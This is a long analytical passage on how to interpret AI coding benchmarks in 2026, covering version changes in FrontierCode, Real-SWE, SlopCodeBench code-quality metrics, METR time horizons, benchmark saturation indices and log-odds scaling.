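| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
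|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Every model scored lower on the new version, although none had become worse. The 45.5% is the best model's score in October 2026 on one set of tasks under one set of rules. It doesn't show how much, if at all, models had improved during the previous year. Measuring a trend requires scores from several dates on the same version, and version 2.0 is less than six weeks old.

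A chart that joins scores from different versions of the benchmark is misleading. The leading Opus scores would appear to rise from 34.3% in June to 53.4% in July, level off at 54.6% in early October and fall to 45.5% at the end of that month. The first score is from version 1.0, the next two are from 1.1 and the last is from 2.0.

Only the middle two scores can be compared. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists them as the scores of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the Main set of version 1.1, both at medium reasoning effort. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each score averages five runs, and a run scores zero if the model consulted a source containing the solution. The gain is 1.2 points, and with 100 tasks the standard error is probably several points, so two scores ten weeks apart can't show whether performance stopped improving or rose moderately.

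Version 1.1 also seems to shrink the gaps between strong models. Gemini 4 Argon was 7 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and 19 points behind on version 2.0. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 might also be further apart on the harder tasks, but Cognition's comparison doesn't include Opus 5.

### Ten tasks from private companies

The same caution applies to Real-SWE, which tests models on code they can't have seen on the public internet. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. Because it holds these licences, Specific Labs has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are not enough.

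In one Real-SWE task, a service issues every invoice without tax, and the model must fix it before billing reopens. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax authority's rate for the buyer's location, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever business they buy from. The instructions omit these details, so the model must find them in the code and the connected services. Hidden checks determine whether the result works, so Real-SWE tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar business rules more than whether a reviewer would like its code.

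Specific Labs ran eight models eight times on each task in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 31.2%. The first two differ by four successes out of 80 runs each. The standard error of the top score would be about 5 points if repeated runs of a task were independent, and about 15 if they always succeeded or failed together, because there would then be in effect only ten results.

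GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2%, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score on the same tasks. This is a large difference between two generations of OpenAI models. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol would be the closer successor, and Specific Labs did not test it. The results are a useful warning that models often fail at ordinary company work, but they are little help in judging whether the failures are becoming rarer.

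### Code that a model has to extend

Poor design often causes problems later, when someone needs to change the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures this by making models build on their own work. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the model receives new requirements and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of its previous conversation.

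In one problem, the model must write a program that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. A model that writes Python's rules into every part of the first version has to rewrite much of it later to support the other languages. The model isn't shown the tests, and the description covers only what the program must do, so the model has to choose the design.

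Besides correctness, Orlanski and colleagues measured verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. Each function f has a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 12 and 64 lines, and another with a CC of 4 and 16 lines. Their masses are 96 and 16, so erosion is 96/112, or 0.86. Splitting the larger function into two that are each below the cutoff would reduce erosion to zero. That would often make the code easier to change, but a pointless split would reduce erosion just as much.

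Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. The models' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 human-written Python projects. Prompts that asked for clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, but quality then declined at the same rate as without those prompts.

No model passed every test for an entire problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This figure is low partly because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed all of the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints and the core tests at 66.8%. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on which tests are counted, and none of these rates shows whether scores are rising or falling over time.

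### Successive models on the same problems

SlopCodeBench does allow comparisons over time, because Orlanski and colleagues ran several generations of models on the same version of the benchmark. The first three columns give the share of checkpoints at which a model passed the tests. Lower scores are better for erosion and verbosity.

| Model | All tests | New tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
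|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

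OpenAI's models wrote much cleaner code with each generation. Erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49, a difference of about five standard errors even if only the 36 problems count as independent. The improvement in the strictest solve rate is far less certain. It rose by half, but that is ten more checkpoints out of 196, or about 1.5 standard errors. Someone looking only at that solve rate could reasonably have called OpenAI's progress flat while code quality was clearly improving.

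Anthropic's Opus models followed a different pattern. They passed more core tests after Opus 4.5, but their code became no cleaner, and the small rise in erosion could be due to chance. Code quality thus failed to improve across three successive models, though over a short period and at one company. Combining different developers' models in one trend can mislead. A chart that placed Opus 4.7 after GPT-5.4 would show erosion jumping from 0.51 to 0.76, although neither company's code changed by nearly that much between those generations.

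SlopCodeBench is a university project with funding from two US government agencies and Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI models. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes no model newer than GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether models from late 2026 continued either pattern.

The same page lists a result that looks more like a plateau. Claude Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 all scored 34.7% on Senior SWE-bench, which reports a "tasteful solve rate". These are strong models, and their score leaves plenty of room for improvement. But one developer released all three within a few months of one another, and on SWE-bench CLI, another test listed there, Opus 5.5 scored 16.6% and Opus 5 scored 14.0%. The case that progress on this kind of work had stalled would be much stronger if later models from several companies also scored about 35%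 on Senior SWE-bench and an audit found its tasks sound.

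## How long a programming task models can finish

Most coding benchmarks have a maximum score, so results have to flatten as models approach it. METR designed its time horizon measure to avoid this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The scale has no maximum because there is always a longer task, but METR has to find such tasks and work out how long they take people.

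### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast.

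Professionals with about five years of experience on average attempted most of these tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the length. Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to its results:

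log( p / (1 − p) ) = β · (log h − log t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task of length t, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. These are equally far from even odds, so the 50% point, which is the model's time horizon, lies halfway between 15 and 240 minutes on a logarithmic scale, at √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. Here β is 1, so doubling a task's length halves the odds of success.

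A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

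### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on this scale

On the 2025 task set, GPT-3.5's horizon was about half a minute and GPT-4's was 5.4 minutes, roughly ten times as long. The original GPT-3.5 models were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested a later one that OpenAI had advertised as equivalent. HumanEval scores varied widely among GPT-3.5 models, so the choice of model could also have affected GPT-3.5's measured horizon.

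The tenfold figure also depends on the choice of tasks. The 66 shortest tasks in the set take people 30 seconds or less, and nearly all the others take at least a minute. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between the two groups. The horizons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fall on either side of that gap, so the choice of tasks may explain part of the difference between them.

METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks in January, and GPT-4's estimated horizon fell to 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9. METR did not retest GPT-3.5, which would have needed a substantially different scaffold. Dividing GPT-4's new horizon by GPT-3.5's old one gives a ratio of six or seven, but the two horizons come from different task sets.

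The revision changed the measured increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 even more. The 25-fold increase that Epoch AI cites comes from the old tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, 61 times GPT-4's, although neither model had changed.

A minute-for-minute comparison can also mislead because tasks do not get harder for AI at the same rate as they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that the two rates match. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

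GPT-4 is near the bottom of this easy stretch and GPT-5 is well above it, so the whole stretch counts towards GPT-5's 25-fold or 61-fold gain over GPT-4. Much less of it counts towards GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5. The larger ratio for GPT-5 therefore does not prove that it improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5.

### The trend to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, since 2019. After the January revision, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

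The horizon kept rising while scores on SWE-bench Verified improved slowly. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the longest measured horizon rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

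By November, METR had added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, which would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026 if the seven-month doubling had continued. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's original guess, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

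### Too few long tasks

The time horizons of the strongest models are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours.

Because there are so few failures on long tasks to constrain the top of the fitted curve, small changes elsewhere in the data can shift the estimated horizon. In a March analysis, METR (2026) replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This could only improve the model's record, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, cut the horizon to 7.2 hours. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR also lowered recent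 models' horizons by up to 20% after fixing a mistake in its method.

*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered the lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Most of these were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning jobs, which AI developers already train their models to do. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes would have considerably lengthened a model's measured time horizon. METR's January revision partly addressed this by more than doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or longer. But adding tasks of the same kinds can't show whether models that do well on them would also do well on other programming work.

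The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong user called ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times, including failed attempts that METR had ignored. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimated, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the error affected only long tasks, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers.

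Changing the tasks affects the trend more. For models since 2023, METR's January revision shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, because older models did worse on the new set and recent ones did better. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The horizon has certainly grown quickly, but the exact rate measured depends partly on the choice of tasks.

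Like other benchmarks, METR's task set can become too easy to measure stronger models accurately. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Its estimates kept rising, with wider error bars, instead of flattening as a percentage score does near 100%.

The tasks METR added by November raised the limit, but making tasks long enough to stay ahead of the models takes many hours of human work. A skilled person would need about 167 working hours for each timed attempt at a one-month task. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would go from 27-hour tasks to one-month tasks in under ten months.

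### Success half the time

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, especially when checking the result takes almost as long as doing the work. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, METR's standard curve gave an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves narrowed that gap by raising the 80% horizon up to twofold or lowering the 50% horizon by up to about a third.

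In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. The choice of threshold therefore had little effect on the measured growth rate, though it matters a great deal when deciding which jobs to give a model. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

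### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can mark. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The horizon could therefore grow faster on them than on work whose quality is hard to measure, such as writing code that a project's maintainers would merge.

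Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy halves of the set. This suggests that messiness reduces the length of task models can finish without stopping that length from growing. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so the result doesn't extend to work that needs human judgement.

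METR added some hard-to-score tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an account of two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weak results are not evidence of a plateau.

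EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's published estimates of the share of its own researchers' tasks that coding agents completed without human help.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these rates, with the logarithmic midpoint of each band as the task length, gives a rough time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. Two bands are barely enough to determine a curve, and OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The figures understate the progress if researchers delegated harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

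Two hours is far less than the 27 hours METR reported for public models. Differences in how people estimate task length could explain much of that gap. When Kwa and colleagues tested real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR bases its horizons on the times of people new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the code, its estimate for the same task would be much shorter.

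A single time horizon also doesn't show how much success varies between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that such data refute forecasts based on METR's chart. He extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026 from their scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which works out at about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's. For matching models, the ratios were 33 and 41. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

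Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job a company can give an agent. But METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is an extrapolation, and the 80% threshold exaggerates the gap if some tasks are impossible for agents, an objection Naam considers. If a fifth of the tasks require a permission that agents lack, no agent can succeed on more than 80% at any length. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this problem, and the rough estimate of it from OpenAI's data more than doubled in seven months.

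### What lengthened the horizon

METR plots horizons against release dates, so its trend reflects everything that changed between models. Rough compute estimates suggest that larger training runs alone can't explain the trend. By Epoch AI's figures, training compute grew about eightfold from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and about eightfold again to GPT-4, while the horizon grew roughly fourfold and then tenfold. GPT-5 probably used less than 13 times GPT-4's compute, but its horizon was 25 to 61 times as long.

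Reasoning training probably helps explain GPT-5's longer horizon. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better logical reasoning, more skilful tool use and better adaptation to mistakes. In a sample of failed runs, repeating an action that hadn't worked accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach models to change approach after a mistake, though larger pretraining runs may help too.

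The scaffold matters less in METR's data. When METR moved the same tasks to new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, though that change could be due to chance. Shifts of this size can change the ranking of two similar models, but they are far too small to explain the growth since GPT-4.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed that by August 2025 developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several pretraining runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He had thought this might bring eight-hour horizons by then, but there was no very large jump. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

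*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, forecast a slowdown for much the same reason as Toby Ord. It put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of training compute. METR's November estimate shows no sign of the slowdown, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year. But a trend fitted over a longer period could miss a slowdown that began only recently.

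Developers are also spending more on running their models. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Some of the rise in completed research tasks may come from this extra computation rather than from better models, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two.

### Whether progress is speeding up

AI now does part of the research that produces the next models, which could shorten the doubling time further. METR's published time horizons don't clearly show this in 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time is much shorter than the seven months measured in 2025, but slightly longer than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) METR estimated in January for models since 2024. The task sets differ, so the increase isn't evidence of a slowdown.

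Stronger evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

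Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff saw the data and had no product to sell, so their finding deserves more weight than a company's own estimate, but the twofold figure is still a judgement.

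METR's finding also covers only one company, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. If people still choose the experiments and wait for chips to run them, a company can automate most of its coding without doubling its rate of progress. Naam, whose internal data came from OpenAI and Google, considers the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of both. This possibility is hard to test because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

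## How to tell a full benchmark from a stalled model

Coding scores have levelled off because models were already near the maximum score, because the test's tasks were faulty, and because developers had temporarily stopped enlarging their training runs. Anyone interpreting a new plateau usually has to decide which of these explains it before the next model's results can settle the question. A few calculations help, but each relies on assumptions that can lead to the wrong answer.

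### Shrinking gains from steady progress

The quickest check is to convert scores into log-odds. For a pass rate p, these are

ln( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Suppose each new generation of models adds one unit to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the first generation is at −2, six successive generations would score about 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains grow from 15 points to 23 and then shrink to 7, although each generation raises the odds by the same factor.

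Now suppose progress does slow after the 50% model, to a quarter of a log-odds unit per generation. The next three models score 56%, 62% and 68%. On an ordinary chart, the step from 50% to 56% looks about as large as the step from 88% to 95%, but in log-odds it is only a quarter as large.

The conversion is accurate only if the ceiling is right. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified was a gain of 0.35 units. If faulty tasks limited honest scores to 83.6%, as OpenAI's audit implied, we have to divide both scores by 0.836 before converting them, and the gain becomes 1.25 units. Later models scored far above 83.6%, so 1.25 is probably too high. But an error in the ceiling can make a slowdown look like rapid progress, or the reverse.

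A gap in difficulty between tasks can also produce a false plateau. If 80% of a benchmark's tasks are ordinary and 20% are much harder, steadily improving models might score 40%, 70%, 79%, 80%, 82%, 90% and 98%. The scores level off near 80% because models at that stage have solved nearly all the ordinary tasks but are not yet good enough for the hard ones. Log-odds level off there too, so only task-by-task results can show that the plateau is false.

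### What each gain costs in compute

Charts that plot scores against release dates don't show how much compute each gain took. Suppose the error rate follows a power law in which ten times the compute halves it. Each ten-point cut in the error rate then takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before: 2.6 times to go from 40% to 30%, 3.8 times from 30% to 20%, and ten times from 20% to 10%.

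If a developer runs short of money, chips or electricity and can't keep multiplying compute, progress will slow in log-odds as well as in points. That would limit scaling in practice, but it would not mean that extra compute had become less useful. Plotting scores against compute instead of dates helps to distinguish a shortage of compute from a drop in its usefulness.

A shortage of either data or parameters can also look like a general limit to scaling. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a law in which whichever is scarcer, data or model size, determines the loss above the floor. While data is scarcer, extra parameters barely reduce the loss. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds the two effects, so a shortage of one does less harm. It implies that Chinchilla's loss would fall by about 0.05 with ten times the parameters, and by about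 0.12 with ten times both the parameters and the data. A developer who had run out of good code to train on could see disappointing results from a larger model even if scaling both would still work.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues propose a formula for deciding whether a benchmark still separates the best models. It compares the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with the noise expected in that gap:

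SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of tasks, and SE is the standard error of a score. The saturation index, S, is close to 1 when the top five models' scores differ by much less than the noise, and close to 0 when the scores are well apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "high" from 0.7, and "very high" from 0.9.

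The exponent α determines how much weight the formula gives to the number of tasks, n. When α is 1, the formula gives the usual standard error. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which replaces n with its square root.

That choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, the best model scores 80.9% and the fifth-best scores 78.0%. The 80.9% was the best score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and the 78.0% is invented.

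| α | Effective number of tasks | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.6 points | 1.14 | 0.28 | Low |
| 0.5 | 22 | 12.1 points | 0.24 | 0.94 | Very high |

With α at 0.5, this benchmark would count as highly saturated even if the top five models were about seven points apart. Most people comparing coding models would consider seven points a substantial lead, and on 500 tasks it usually is.

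With α at 1, the label "low" is also misleading, because it implies that the benchmark is barely saturated even though it can't reliably separate the first model from the fifth. The 2.9-point gap between them is only 1.14 standard errors, well short of the 1.96 that a conventional significance test requires. The benchmark would need about 1,500 tasks to make a gap of this size significant, or somewhat fewer if testers compared the models task by task.

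Akhtar and colleagues chose an exponent of 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would make the noise on the largest ones almost disappear. But a large test does measure small differences more precisely, at least as far as luck in the choice of questions is concerned. A better argument for the lower exponent is that prompts, scaffolds and faulty tasks add errors that don't shrink as a test grows. An exponent of 0.5 allows for those errors only crudely, and the data don't determine how large the allowance should be.

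When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept their label. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore useful for comparing how close together the top models score on two benchmarks, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular benchmark is full.

### Saturation, stagnation and time

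Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the maximum. They call it stagnation if the scores are indistinguishable but still have room to improve. Stagnation may come from a weakness shared by current models, from noise or from faults in the test, and a new training method may end it.

The index, S, measures only how close together the models' scores are. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leaders are near the ceiling by definition. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S was 0.92. On LiveBench, a broad test that its makers update regularly to limit contamination, the top five were within about one point of one another at around 79%, and S was 0.99. LiveBench had the higher index even though it had some 20 points left and MATH-500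 was almost full.

S also comes from a single snapshot of a leaderboard, so it doesn't show whether scores are rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top models is shrinking. If five companies improve quickly and one that was behind catches up, S rises even though none of them has stalled. The invented SWE-bench example would have had an S of 0.94 in February 2026, two months before Anthropic reported a score 13 points higher.

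### What protected benchmarks from saturation

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, including HumanEval, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. These counts use an α of 0.5 and would change with a different α. LiveCodeBench had an index of 0.77, with its top five models 3.9 points apart, even though its makers keep adding new problems.

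Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included other properties.

Larger tests were also less saturated, but part of that result follows from the formula. If the 500-task example had four times as many tasks and every score stayed the same, S would fall from 0.94 to 0.89. Larger tests are still worth having because they can detect smaller differences, but the correlation doesn't show that models take longer to master them.

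Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Several features that people often recommend made no clear difference:

- **Private questions.** Benchmarks with hidden test sets were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 had hidden sets, however, so a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.
- **Open-ended answers.** Tests that ask for free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests.
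- **Several languages.** Multilingual tests looked less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- **Varied wording.** Tests built from fixed templates did not differ significantly from the rest.

Hidden questions still guard against memorised answers, even if the leaders end up just as close together.

### Tasks that leave out information

Some tasks have a ceiling because the request doesn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling for any task:

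R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

X is the request and Y is the desired output. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone reads the request, and the mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much of that uncertainty the request removes. R* is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the request removes.

Suppose a customer could want any of 16 equally likely behaviours from a program. Choosing among 16 takes four yes-or-no questions, so H(Y) is 4 bits. If the request rules out all but four behaviours, it supplies 2 of the 4 bits, and R* is 0.5. A programmer with only this request can do no better than pick one of the four and be right a quarter of the time, so R* is not a pass rate. If the customer then answers two well-chosen questions, no uncertainty remains and R* rises to 1.

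Majumdar proves that no model of any design or size can exceed R*. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can lose information about its subject but can't add any. A model works from the request, so its output can't carry more information about the customer's wishes than the request does.

The gap, 1 − R*, has two components. One is missing information that could be supplied, such as the rest of a codebase or the customer's answer to a question. The other comes from matters of taste with no settled answer, as in much creative writing. According to Majumdar, coding tasks with a complete specification have no gap, and added context can close the gap for those with a vague specification.

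About two-thirds of GPT-5's successes on SWE-Bench Pro depended on the detailed requirements, which fits this account. Without them, the model failed on tasks it could otherwise solve, so a larger model would not have been the obvious remedy. Coding agents can also find some of the missing details themselves by reading files, running programs or asking questions.

Several assumptions limit how the theorem applies to coding. Many different programs can meet the same specification, so even a complete specification doesn't determine the program's exact text. Majumdar gets a ceiling of 1 by treating all programs with the same behaviour as equivalent. A benchmark whose tests require particular function names has a lower ceiling than the task, which is how faulty tests create a noise ceiling.

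The theorem also assumes that the model has no information about the hidden context beyond what the request reveals. A model that has memorised a project's fixes breaks this assumption and can score above a ceiling calculated from the task description alone.

A ceiling of 1 means only that missing information doesn't rule out a perfect score. Models may still fall short for other reasons. A 2,000-digit number fully determines its prime factors, but finding them may take more computation than anyone has. Similarly, a large program can be hard to write even when its specification is complete, so scaling could still run into a limit on fully specified code.

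Majumdar uses the saturation index as evidence that different kinds of task have different ceilings. On most writing benchmarks, the top scores were close together and well below the maximum, while saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores. The theory predicts this pattern, but stagnation would also produce it, and a better training method can end stagnation. A leaderboard alone can't show that the remaining errors come from missing information. Someone would have to add the information and test the models again.

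### Joining benchmarks on one scale

When a benchmark fills up, testers replace it with a harder one, and the record of progress breaks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join the pieces by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α (unrelated to the α in the saturation index). The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

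A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each extra unit of capability adds α to the log-odds, so the formula generalizes the log-odds illustration.

The method relies on models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose one group of models was tested on an easy benchmark, another group on a hard one, and a few models on both. The scores of those few show how much harder the second benchmark is, so both groups can be placed on the same scale. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once by finding the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores.

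Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

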